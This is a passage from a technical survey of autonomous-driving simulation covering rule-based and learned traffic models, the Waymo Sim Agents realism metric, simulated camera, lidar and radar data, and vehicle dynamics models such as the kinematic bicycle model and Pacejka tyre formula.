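The rules can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a policy pulls out at 10 metres per second, only 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15. The Krauss rule gives the car behind a safe speed of about 10.5, and the car slows to it by braking at almost exactly 4.5 metres per second squared. The cars don't collide, so the policy passes. A human driver braking equally hard would have to start within about 1.8 seconds, and a driver glancing at a phone might not. The policy could cut in like this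 thousands of times in SUMO without a collision, so an engineer would have to check how hard the other cars braked to notice the fault.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), another car-following rule that many planning benchmarks use. IDM drivers are predictable and cooperative, so a policy may look robust because it has adapted to them. The paper also shows that a planner can score well on nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, by doing little more than following its lane and checking for collisions.

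Their own results give their argument mixed support. They ran several planners in 1,000 highly interactive scenes with different kinds of traffic. PDM, a rule-based planner, scored 24 out of 100 among IDM drivers and 30 among drivers controlled by SMART, a learned traffic model. In randomly chosen scenes, PDM instead scored higher among IDM drivers (64) than among SMART drivers (61). A policy trained by self-play, in traffic made up of copies of itself, scored 59 in the interactive scenes with the same kind of traffic but only 45 among IDM drivers. Testing a policy in the kind of traffic it trained in seems to raise its score at least as much as testing it in polite traffic does.

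Simulated drivers that follow simple rules can also cause false alarms, which are collisions that may have little to do with the policy under test. An IDM driver responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark with learned traffic, reports that IDM drivers therefore react late in complex situations and collide more often with the ego vehicle.

### Learning traffic from recordings

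The rival approach trains a neural network on recorded trajectories. Much of this work uses the robotaxi company Waymo's Open Motion Dataset, which has about 487,000 nine-second training scenes. SMART, which won Waymo's traffic simulation challenge in 2024, divides recorded motion into half-second pieces and matches each piece to one of a fixed vocabulary of typical movements. It then predicts each road user's next movement from the map and all road users' past movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. The simulator moves the road users accordingly and repeats the process.

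A learned model can pick up habits that nobody has written a rule for, but its small errors build up from step to step until the scene no longer resembles its training recordings, and there it has trouble. A fine-tuning method, CAT-K, reduces this problem. During training, the model generates its own drive, and at each step the program considers the model's most likely moves and picks the one that stays closest to the recording. This teaches the model to recover from its own small errors.

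The recordings are also incomplete. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, point out that a recording car's sensors may capture the vehicle ahead braking but not the obstacle that made it brake. A model trained on such scenes learns to make its simulated cars sometimes stop for no reason. Rather than retrain the original model, the researchers trained a second network to score each candidate move using the whole simulated scene. This reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%.

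### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

The main test of learned traffic simulators is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants get a map and one second of recorded traffic, and simulate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for every road user in the scene. The challenge then uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded future was. Ideally it would compare them with the full range of things that could have happened, but only one future was recorded.

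The scoring program does this one feature at a time. For speed, for example, it builds a histogram of a car's simulated speeds and looks up the bin that contains the recorded speed. If a quarter of the simulated values fall in that bin, the recorded value gets a probability of 0.25. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the full score as

$$\text{realism} = \sum_{d} w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat P_{d,a}\left(k^*_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

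where $d$ is a feature, $w_d$ its weight, and $k^*$ the bin that contains the recorded value for road user $a$ at time $t$. The bracket is a geometric mean over all the recorded values in $V$. A geometric mean falls sharply if any value is close to zero, so a model loses a lot by treating something that really happened as nearly impossible.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights of the ten features in the 2025 version. Colliding and leaving the road count for 0.25 each, half the total. The four kinematic features, which cover speed, acceleration and turning, count for 0.05 each. The rest of the weight goes to distances from other road users and the road edge, time to collision, and running red lights.

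In practice, the scale is narrower than 0 to 1. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a score of 0.3985 for a model that keeps every agent moving at constant velocity, and 0.833 for the recorded future itself. The table seems to mix versions of the metric, so these limits are approximate.

### SUMO's results

Liang converted the Waymo scenes into SUMO networks and entered SUMO in the challenge as if it were a learned model. Much of the conversion was guesswork. The recording cars usually captured only the traffic lights facing them, so Liang inferred the others from how vehicles moved and from standard signal sequences. The recordings don't include vehicles' destinations, so Liang used a search program to find plausible routes. Liang set each driver's preferred speed from the one second of recorded motion and chose many other driver settings at random.

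The results are for SUMO with extra code, added to handle vehicles that its own rules don't cover. The code held parked cars still, because they would otherwise have set off immediately. It also held cars waiting slightly past the stop line at a red light, which would have driven straight into the junction, and vehicles too far from any lane. Vehicles closer to a lane but still off the network kept moving at their last recorded speed and rate of turn.

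The table gives the scores on the 2024 version of the challenge. The last column is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 simulated ones.

| Model | Realism | Kinematic | Interactive | Map-based | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7511 | 0.4445 | 0.8053 | 0.8571 | 1.54 m |
| BehaviorGPT | 0.7473 | 0.4333 | 0.7997 | 0.8593 | 1.41 m |
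| GUMP | 0.7431 | 0.4780 | 0.7887 | 0.8359 | 1.60 m |
| MVTE | 0.7302 | 0.4503 | 0.7706 | 0.8381 | 1.68 m |
| VBD | 0.7200 | 0.4169 | 0.7819 | 0.8137 | 1.47 m |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.6988 | 0.4304 | 0.7114 | 0.8360 | 1.88 m |
| SUMO | 0.6532 | 0.3294 | 0.7153 | 0.7585 | 5.83 m |

SUMO came last overall, though it narrowly beat TrafficBots on interactions. Liang stresses that it reached about 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with SMART's 8 million. That percentage overstates SUMO's relative performance, because even constant velocity scores about 0.4. SUMO closes about three-fifths of the gap between the constant-velocity score and the score of the recorded future, and SMART closes about four-fifths.

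SUMO scored 26% below SMART on kinematics, 11% below on interactions and 12% below on the map. But the kinematic features have little weight, so they account for less than a quarter of the overall difference. Interactions account for about 41% and the map for 35%, so better acceleration profiles alone would not bring SUMO level with SMART.

The simulators' ranking changed when Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds. SUMO had an off-road rate of 0.0073, compared with 0.0206 for SMART and 0.1526 for TrafficBots. Its collision rate was 0.0047, compared with 0.0035 for SMART and 0.2507 for TrafficBots. In one SMART simulation, cars turning left failed to yield to oncoming traffic after about 50 seconds, and several crashed. In a TrafficBots simulation, one car had left the road by 30 seconds, and by 50 seconds it was driving in a direction unrelated to any road.

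This is good evidence that SUMO stays stable for longer than TrafficBots, but weaker evidence that it is realistic. SUMO's vehicles follow lanes by design, which partly explains their low off-road rate. Real road users also leave the mapped road, and Lu and colleagues put the off-road rate in the recordings at about 17% by the end of the eight seconds. The recorded scenes last only nine seconds, so Liang had no minute-long recordings to compare the simulations with.

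Rates from different papers aren't comparable either. Wang and colleagues report that SMART's vehicles left the road in 12.5% of cases within eight seconds. That is six times Liang's figure for a full minute, so the two papers must calculate the rate differently.

### Scores since 2024

The leading scores have risen since the version Liang used, but much of the rise comes from changes to the metric. In 2025, Waymo added the red-light feature and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles. Pei and colleagues re-scored a small version of SMART with the new metric and got 0.7814. Their model, SMART-R1, scored 0.7858 and was first on the leaderboard when they submitted it.

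According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not running formal challenges in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865 for a model trained only to imitate. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for theirs, but they assumed a perfect red-light score for every model in their comparison, and *AutoWorld* lists the same model at 0.7857. Differences this small hardly matter. When Ahmadi and colleagues re-scored several of the 2024 models in the table, each gained 0.016 to 0.018. If SUMO gained about as much, it would still trail the leaders by more than 0.11.

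The leading models have nearly stopped improving, but this doesn't mean that simulated traffic is nearly perfect. SMART-R1 scores 0.97 on collisions and 0.96 on staying on the road, which leaves little room for improvement on measures that make up half the total weight, but it scores only 0.39 on speed. Pei et al. and Ahmadi et al. used the realism score itself as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a higher score may partly reflect optimization for the metric rather than more realistic traffic. Ahmadi et al. acknowledge that the plateau may come from flaws in the metric.

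Scoring simulated traffic against recorded traffic can penalise reasonable driving. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park. The simulated car reasonably went straight on and stayed on the road, but it got a low map score because the recorded car had turned. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise made a recorded car appear to hit the road boundary. A model that avoided the boundary scored lower than one that sometimes hit it. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of the scenes.

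### Reactions to an unusual ego vehicle

A realism score in Waymo's challenge can't show how simulated drivers would react to an unusual driving policy, because they never encounter one. Entrants simulate the ego vehicle too, and Waymo judges it by how well it imitates the recorded car. The rules require separate models for the ego vehicle and the traffic so that someone could later substitute a different ego policy, but Waymo doesn't substitute one when scoring.

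*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests how well simulated cars react by making the ego vehicle depart from its recorded path. When the surrounding cars replayed their recordings, many collided with it. All the learned models reduced these collisions substantially, so they do react to some extent. But the most realistic models were not always the best at reacting. MTR, originally a model for predicting trajectories, imitated the recordings less well than a diffusion model called CTG on two measures, but its cars collided with the ego vehicle less often. CAT-K made SMART more realistic but slightly worse at reacting. Imitation training rarely exposes a model to an ego vehicle that departs from its recording.

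A good reaction is also hard to define. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes a simulator with adjustable traffic, reports that replacing replayed cars with reactive ones raised the share of ordinary tests without a collision from 92.3% to 98.9%. Many of the earlier collisions were probably false alarms, caused by replayed cars that couldn't brake, but others may have been real faults that the reactive cars hid by yielding. The percentages don't show how many were of each kind.

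In a set of scenes with dense interactions, a developer using the same simulator could change the ego vehicle's collision rate about sevenfold just by adjusting how aggressively the other vehicles drive. The ego vehicle collided in 2.1% of cases with the most conservative traffic, 3.8% under the default setting and 15.6% with the most aggressive traffic.

Chang and colleagues tried to judge simulated traffic by how it affects planners' scores. They scored 38 planners among replayed cars, cars controlled by CAT-K, and cars controlled by their own model, which they trained by self-play guided by a learned model. Scores with their own model correlated least with scores from replay, which they take as a sign that its cars react more realistically. This is not strong evidence, because cars that reacted at random would also lower the correlation.

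None of these tests compares simulated reactions with real ones. A recording shows how people responded to what the recorded car did, and nobody knows how they would have responded if it had cut in or stopped without warning. Testers can, however, run the same policy among several kinds of traffic, as Distelzweig and colleagues did. If the policy passes with cautious drivers but fails with aggressive ones, the pass depended on the other drivers giving way.

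## Simulated sensors compared with recorded sensor data

Traffic models determine where the other road users are. If a policy drives from camera, lidar or radar data, the simulator must also compute how those road users appear to the sensor. Game engines do this from a 3D world built by artists. Neural reconstruction simulators re-render recorded drives, and generative simulators produce video with a neural network. All three can make convincing images, but a perception system or policy may still react differently to those images than to real ones.

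### Cameras, lidars and radars in a game engine

A game engine stores each object as a mesh of small triangles with colours and materials. To make an image, the graphics processor projects the triangles onto the image plane, finds the nearest surface behind each pixel, and calculates how much light that surface sends to the camera. Further steps imitate the camera's lens and electronics. CARLA's camera has settings for exposure, grain, lens distortion, glare and motion blur.

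These settings don't describe any particular camera unless an engineer calibrates them. In a real camera, noise gets worse as the light fades. Many cameras also read out the image row by row, which makes a passing car look slightly slanted, whereas CARLA renders the whole image at one instant. Exposure matters most in places such as tunnel exits, where a real camera may produce an almost white image for a moment. If the simulated camera adapts faster, the policy never encounters those images in simulation.

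For a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, the simulator casts a straight line for each pulse and records the first surface it hits. *Mind the Domain Gap*, a 2025 comparison of real and synthetic lidar data, notes that CARLA's model also includes signal attenuation and dropped points. By default, a hit at $d$ metres gets an intensity of $e^{-0.004d}$, and CARLA drops 45% of points at random. The formula doesn't account for material, so a white van and a black car at 50 metres both get an intensity of 0.82. A real lidar might get too little light back from the black car to detect most of its points, whereas random dropping almost never removes so many points from one car.

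A real lidar beam widens with distance. If it spreads by 3 milliradians, the spot is 15 centimetres across at 50 metres, so one pulse can hit both the edge of a car and the wall behind it and produce two returns. A simulator that models each pulse as a single line produces only one return. Some lidar simulators built for remote sensing cast several lines inside each beam, which takes more computing.

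A spinning lidar's rolling scan also distorts moving objects, because a turn typically takes a tenth of a second. If an oncoming car fills a tenth of the view and closes at 30 metres per second, it moves 30 centimetres between the first and last pulse that hit it. CARLA holds the scene still while it computes the points for a step, so its cars keep their shape. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) adds this distortion and two other effects that the library's developers found missing elsewhere: the uneven scan patterns of newer lidars, and ghost objects caused by stray reflections.

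Radar loses the most realism when simplified. CARLA casts lines within a cone and reports the distance, direction and closing speed of whatever they hit. Real radio waves bounce between objects, so an echo that travels by way of a guardrail can make a second, non-existent car appear behind the guardrail, an effect called multipath. Drain covers and signs return strong echoes, known as clutter, that can look like obstacles. CARLA's radar produces neither, so a test in CARLA can't show whether a policy would brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

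There is little published evidence on how much the differences between simulated and recorded sensor data matter. *S2R-Bench* (2025) compares the accuracy of object detectors in real and simulated bad weather. For one radar, a simulation method matched the accuracy in real fog, but this was an easy test because fog hardly affects radar. For lidar, one method matched the accuracy in real fog, while another overstated it by 16.3%. In the benchmark's more extreme cases, a detector scored several times higher on simulated data than on real data.

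Simulators can instead learn the missing effects from recordings. *LiDARsim* (2020) computes a lidar sweep from physics, then uses a neural network to make it more like real sweeps. More recent simulators learn the whole scene from recordings.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Most current reconstruction simulators use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as millions of soft, coloured blobs. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, describe a closed-loop simulator of this kind. Each blob is a function of position $\mathbf{x}$:

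$$G(\mathbf{x}) = \alpha \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\mu)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the blob's centre, $\Sigma$ sets its size and orientation, and $\alpha$ is its opacity. To colour a pixel, the renderer sorts the blobs along the line of sight from near to far and blends their colours $c_i$:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha'_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha'_j)$$

where $\alpha'_i$ is the opacity of blob $i$ at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they supply 60% and 20% of the colour. The remaining 20% comes from whatever is behind them.

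The program builds the model from a recorded drive and the camera's position in each frame. It renders the blobs from those positions and adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Each moving car has its own set of blobs so that the simulator can put it elsewhere. During a test, the policy chooses a path, a vehicle model moves the camera along it, and the renderer produces the new view.

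AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, divides this work among separate programs for rendering, physics, traffic and the policy. Its standard renderer, NuRec, also uses Gaussian splatting. In the AlpaSim challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) describes, the other cars followed their recorded paths. HUGSIM can instead control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model or choose paths that bring one of them as close as possible to the ego vehicle.

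*SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that reconstruct scenes with neural radiance fields, an earlier technique, need hours of fitting per scene and render only one or two images per second. Standard splatting renders much faster but assumes a simple pinhole camera, which suits neither fisheye lenses nor a lidar's rolling scan. *SaLF* instead divides the scene into small cubes. Its renderer can project the cubes onto an image quickly or trace individual beams through them.

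NuRec needs about 75 minutes to fit a scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026), also from NVIDIA, cuts this to about 1.5 seconds with a network trained on some 40,000 clips to predict the blobs directly. It also estimates a colour correction for each camera to account for differences in white balance and darkening towards the edges of the image. Its quality is only slightly lower than NuRec's, but it gives each moving blob just three positions in time, too few to reproduce a pedestrian's stride.

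### Away from the recorded path

A reconstruction is most accurate where the recording car drove. Elsewhere it may have to show surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van. Zhou and colleagues add cars to a scene using models made from photographs taken from all sides, which avoids this problem for the added cars.

A less obvious problem is that the model can place points on the road surface at the wrong distance. Suppose a lane marking is 10 metres ahead, and the model places it 12 metres away along the same line of sight, slightly below the road. The marking still appears in the right place from the recorded viewpoint, but it appears about 33 centimetres out of place from 2 metres to the side. The recording car drove along a single path, so its images often don't contain enough information to rule out such errors.

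HUGSIM reduces distortion in simulated road surfaces by forcing nearby patches of road to be almost flat. Zhou and colleagues measured the result with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. For road surfaces, KID was 0.039 at viewpoints on the recorded path and 0.196 at viewpoints off it. Without the flatness rule, the off-path KID rose to 0.249. However, the version without the rule had slightly better pixel accuracy on the path, so an engineer who checked only recorded viewpoints would have picked the model that renders roads less realistically off the path.

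In a closed-loop test, the simulated images are least reliable when the policy has made a mistake. If the policy starts to drift, the lane markings in the images bend, and the simulator's distortion may then make it drift further or steer it back.

### Generating the view

A generative simulator can produce views that the cameras did not record. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model starts from one image and a text description of the weather and lighting. AlpaSim then draws a rough sketch of the camera's view from the vehicle's new position, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. The model refines random noise into frames that fit the sketch, the text and the previous frames.

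Developers can therefore change the weather by editing the text and the traffic by moving the boxes. Unusual objects are harder to simulate, and the model often produced artefacts or inconsistent motion when the developers added an object to the first image without a matching box. They trained another version with some boxes removed at random, and it learned to infer plausible motion from the images.

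NVIDIA replayed the same drives through NuRec and OmniDreams to compare the two approaches away from the recorded path. Near the path, their videos were about equally close to real video. Further away, NuRec's video got much worse, while OmniDreams' changed far less. However, the comparison only measures whether the video looks like driving footage in general. If the recording never showed what was behind a parked lorry, the generated video may show a realistic side street there that doesn't exist.

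The images also drift over time. NVIDIA measured this with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a similar statistic for video, where lower again means a closer match. The FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. With an earlier training method, it reached 409.2. The single-camera version uses only the first image and the last 24 frames, which cover less than a second of video. A van that leaves the view may therefore come back in another colour, although its box keeps it in the right place.

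Another limitation is that the frames arrive in blocks. With four cameras, a block covers 533 milliseconds, and the policy has to fix its path for the whole block. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7.4 metres before the policy can respond to a new image, so the system is a poor test of how well the policy makes quick corrections.

The table shows reported rendering speeds. NeuRAD is an earlier reconstruction method that Zhou and colleagues tested alongside HUGSIM. Image sizes and scenes differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

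| Simulator | Output | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRAD | One camera | 2.6 frames per second | One RTX 3090 |
| HUGSIM | One camera | 89 frames per second | One RTX 3090 |
| SaLF | One camera | Over 50 frames per second | One RTX 3090 |
| SaLF | Lidar | Over 600 sweeps per second | One RTX 3090 |
| OmniDreams | One camera | 68 frames per second | One GB300 |
| OmniDreams | Four cameras | 12 frames per second per camera | One GB300 |
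| OmniDreams | Four cameras | 105 frames per second per camera | 16 GB300s |

The RTX 3090 is a consumer graphics card and the GB300 is a far more powerful data-centre processor, so the speeds understate the difference in computing power required. OmniDreams also reaches these speeds with a simplified final stage, which worsened its FVD from 24.8 to 45.4 in a separate test, so its best speed and best image quality come from different configurations.

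Waymo (2026) has a similar system, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates lidar data as well as video, and engineers can control it through driving commands, scene layouts or text. A more efficient variant handles longer scenes. Waymo shows examples such as a tornado and an elephant on the road, but gives no figures for speed or error. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the announcement also included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The examples are good evidence that such scenes can be generated, but not that a policy would behave the same way in real ones.

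### Realism as a detector or policy experiences it

Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, set a strict standard for simulated lidar: the driving software should perform exactly as it would in the same real-world scenario. They compared paired real and simulated scenarios and identified motion blur, material reflectance and accurate vehicle shapes as important. Their poster on the study adds that simulators shouldn't ignore secondary returns. CARLA's standard lidar leaves out motion blur, material reflectance and secondary returns, and the accuracy of its vehicle shapes depends on the 3D models.

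Scores for how realistic simulated sensor data looks can be very misleading. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, Chen and Kuo (2026) describe their entry in a contest to train lidar detectors on simulated copies of two real junctions. The organisers tested the detectors on real roadside scans. They also scored the realism of 50 synthetic scans by pooling the points and comparing them with points from 50 real scans.

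Unaltered scans of the simulated junction in Hannover scored 0.589 for realism. Chen and Kuo then divided the space into small cells and filled each with as many points as real scans had there. About 71% of the points were at random positions within their cells, yet the score rose to 0.947, close to the 0.949 for real scans compared with other real scans. The measure ignores individual objects, so it doesn't measure whether a cluster of points still has the shape of a car. Chen and Kuo won the Hannover track with a combined score of 0.5541, which implies a mean detection accuracy of only about 0.2 out of 1.

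The detectors benefited from more basic corrections. Simulated cars measured 3.4 by 1.4 metres in the scans, compared with 4.0 by 1.8 metres for real ones, and real objects had about twice as many points at the same distance. Chen and Kuo corrected both differences and trained the detectors further. Average precision for cars, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from about 0.56 to 0.63 on real validation scans. The sensors were fixed in place, so the gain might differ for a lidar on a moving car.

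*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) proposes a simple check that could catch the second fault. It compares the number of LiDAR points on real and simulated objects at each distance. The method needs only point clouds and boxes around the objects, but it does not predict how well driving software will perform.

In a small camera trial in Munich, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, drove a modified Volkswagen along a 450-metre residential street. A neural network steered using the front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 kilometres per hour. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA and had the same network drive it three times with CARLA's own images and three times with images from a Gaussian splatting model.

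With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and hit another car once, and it never completed more than 23% of the route. With the splatting images, it completed all three runs, as it had on the real street. If the engineers had used only CARLA's images, they would have rejected a network that could drive the real street.

The runs with splatting images still differed from the real ones. The car was outside the corridor of the real drives 67.3% of the time, and was then about half a metre outside it on average. Its steering was also smoother than in reality. The trial covered one street with parked cars and no moving traffic, and the splatting model came from a recording of the same street. The trial provides strong evidence that CARLA's images caused false alarms for this network, but little evidence about whether splatting images would reveal real faults.

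Rendered images can also be useful in training. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) moved a car off its recorded path, rendered the new views and computed a suitable path from there. They kept the sideways shift within 2 metres and discarded scenes that rendered poorly. Adding these examples to real data improved the scores of camera-based planners by up to 8.6 points on the navhard benchmark and up to 2.9 on navtest. Much of navhard consists of scenes rendered with Gaussian splatting, so some of the gain there may come from familiarity with such images. The navtest gain is better evidence that rendered images help, because navtest uses real scenes.

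Generated images have given similar results to real ones. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy further on rare events such as road works, using side and rear views that were either real or generated from the front camera. In AlpaSim, the policy scored 0.764 with the real views and 0.748 with the generated ones, up from 0.716 without either. The collision percentages suggest there were only about 18 test scenes, so the difference between real and generated views could easily be due to chance.

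NVIDIA has also checked whether its newer simulators rank policies in the same order as NuRec. Instant NuRec did so for five policy configurations in 140 scenes, and OmniDreams did so for four in 501 scenes. The OmniDreams result is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four configurations were the same policy with four cameras, two cameras and one, which are easy to rank correctly. That test also counted collisions and departures from the road only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec's images are best. Both comparisons used NuRec in place of the real world, so they would not reveal any error that it shares with the newer simulators.

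### Policies that receive only object positions

Many policies never receive an image. GPUDrive, for example, gives them the positions and speeds of nearby road users, which the simulator already has. Photorealistic images would make no difference to such a policy during training, and rendering them would be very slow. Rendering a billion camera frames at HUGSIM's speed would take one graphics card about 130 days, compared with about 33 hours for a billion steps of training in GPUDrive.

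A real car's perception system has to detect and locate objects from sensor data, and it makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues criticise simulators that supply true positions for leaving the perception system untested. A policy trained only on true positions may pass too close to a cyclist when the estimated position is half a metre out.

An object list with modelled errors is a compromise that needs little computation. The simulator takes the true list, shifts some positions, delays the data, deletes a few objects and adds false ones, which takes little more than a few random numbers per object. Making the errors realistic is harder, especially over time. If the simulator hides each pedestrian with an independent probability of 10% in every frame, the chance of missing one for ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. But a real detector that misses someone in dark clothes will probably miss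 them in the next frame too. A policy trained with independent errors may learn that missing pedestrians always reappear at once.

Chen and Kuo's results show how persistent such errors can be. At the Hannover junction, 60% of the false pedestrian detections were in places where the detector reported a pedestrian in at least half of all frames. At the other junction, in Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were objects such as bollards, bins and shrubs, which the simulated copy lacked. A moving car would not have the same bollard in view all day, but its detector could still report a pedestrian there for several seconds. Random noise in the object list would not prepare a policy for such persistent errors.

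Realistic sensor data is therefore still useful for these policies outside the training loop. Engineers can run the perception system on recorded or well-tested simulated data, measure which objects it misses and for how long, and build those errors into the fast simulator. They then need far fewer rendered frames, mainly to test the perception system and the policy together.

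## Vehicle models compared with measured driving

The simulator has to compute how the vehicle moves in response to the policy's steering and pedal commands. The simplest models use only geometry, while the most detailed ones use the forces on each tyre. Their results are similar in gentle driving on a dry road but diverge as the tyres approach the limit of their grip, which happens in emergencies and, on ice, in ordinary driving.

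### The kinematic bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. It assumes that each wheel travels exactly where it points. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write it as

$$\dot x = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot y = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta$$

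$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position of the centre of mass, $\psi$ is the heading, $v$ is the speed and $\delta$ is the steering angle of the front wheel. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel.

In this model, a family car with 2.84 metres between its axles needs a steering angle of about 3.3 degrees to follow a bend with a 50-metre radius at any speed.

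A real car needs a sideways force from its tyres to stay in the bend. Its sideways acceleration is $v^2/R$, where $R$ is the radius, and on a flat road the tyres can supply at most about $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. The highest possible speed is therefore

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Polack and colleagues recommend using the kinematic model only below half of that acceleration, $0.5\mu g$. They found this threshold by comparing the model with a more detailed simulated vehicle, not a real car. The table applies both limits to the 50-metre bend, and its road surfaces are rough equivalents.

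| Friction coefficient | Tyres lose grip at | Kinematic model recommended up to | Highest speed the kinematic model allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (dry asphalt) | 21.0 m/s (76 km/h) | 14.9 m/s (53 km/h) | Any |
| 0.6 (wet asphalt) | 17.2 m/s (62 km/h) | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) | Any |
| 0.3 (packed snow) | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) | 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) | Any |

### Slip and the tyre curve

A dynamic bicycle model keeps the two merged wheels but computes the forces that their tyres produce:

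$$m(\dot v_y + v_x\dot\psi) = F_f\cos\delta + F_r$$

$$I_z\ddot\psi = l_f F_f\cos\delta - l_r F_r$$

The first equation sets the car's mass times its sideways acceleration equal to the sideways forces from the front and rear tyres, $F_f$ and $F_r$. The second does the same for rotation, where $I_z$ is the car's resistance to being turned. $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the car's forward and sideways speeds.

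A rolling tyre produces a sideways force when it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in. The difference is the slip angle, which for the front and rear wheels is

$$\alpha_f = \delta - \arctan\frac{v_y + l_f\dot\psi}{v_x}, \qquad \alpha_r = -\arctan\frac{v_y - l_r\dot\psi}{v_x}$$

At small slip angles the force grows in proportion to the angle, and a linear tyre model extends that straight line indefinitely. The force from a real tyre levels off and then falls. Engineers usually describe this with Hans Pacejka's Magic Formula, which Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, give as

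$$F = D\sin\left(C\arctan\left(B\alpha - E\left(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha\right)\right)\right)$$

$D$ is the peak force, and $B$, $C$ and $E$ set the shape of the curve. Bou Ghosn and colleagues plot an example with $B=10$, $C=2.2$, $D=2500$ and $E=1$, for a tyre that carries a load of 3,000 newtons. At a slip angle of 1 degree, the formula gives a force of about 920 newtons and the straight line gives 960. At 6 degrees, the formula gives 2,490 newtons, almost the peak, while the straight line gives 5,760. By 15 degrees, the force from the formula has dropped to about 2,340 newtons, so a policy that responds to a slide by steering further into the bend gets less force, which it could not learn from a simulator with linear tyres.

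More detailed vehicle models can also cause trouble at low speed. They divide by the car's speed to calculate the slip angle, so their equations break down as the car comes to a stop. The kinematic model avoids this problem and is often the better choice for stop-and-go traffic.

### Braking and steering together

A tyre has to share its grip between braking and steering. *DynLimit*, the benchmark for driving near the limits of grip, handles this by computing the forward force $F_x^0$ and the sideways force $F_y^0$ separately, then shrinking both if their combination exceeds the available friction:

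$$(F_x, F_y) = \frac{(F_x^0, F_y^0)}{\max\left(1,\ \sqrt{(F_x^0)^2+(F_y^0)^2}\,/\,(\mu F_z)\right)}$$

$F_z$ is the load on the wheel. If the car needs 2,500 newtons both lengthwise and sideways from a tyre with 2,700 newtons of available friction, the tyre delivers only about 1,900 in each direction.

In the bend with a 50-metre radius and a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car travelling at 20 metres per second uses 8.0 of the available 8.8 metres per second squared to stay in its lane. Because braking and cornering accelerations act at right angles, that leaves 3.7 for braking, less than half of what the car would have on a straight road. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a speed of 12 metres per second, only 0.6 is left. The car therefore cannot brake hard for a pedestrian and stay in its lane, but a kinematic model lets it do both unless the developer limits the combined acceleration.

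### Load transfer and multibody models

A four-wheel model also tracks how much weight each tyre carries. In a bend, weight moves to the outer wheels, whose share of the load is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{h\,a_y}{t\,g}$$

where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass, $t$ is the distance between the left and right wheels, and $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration. The car in DynLimit has a centre of mass 0.55 metres high and a track of 1.6 metres. At $0.8g$ its outer wheels carry 77.5% of the weight. This reduces total grip, because a tyre's grip grows more slowly than its load.

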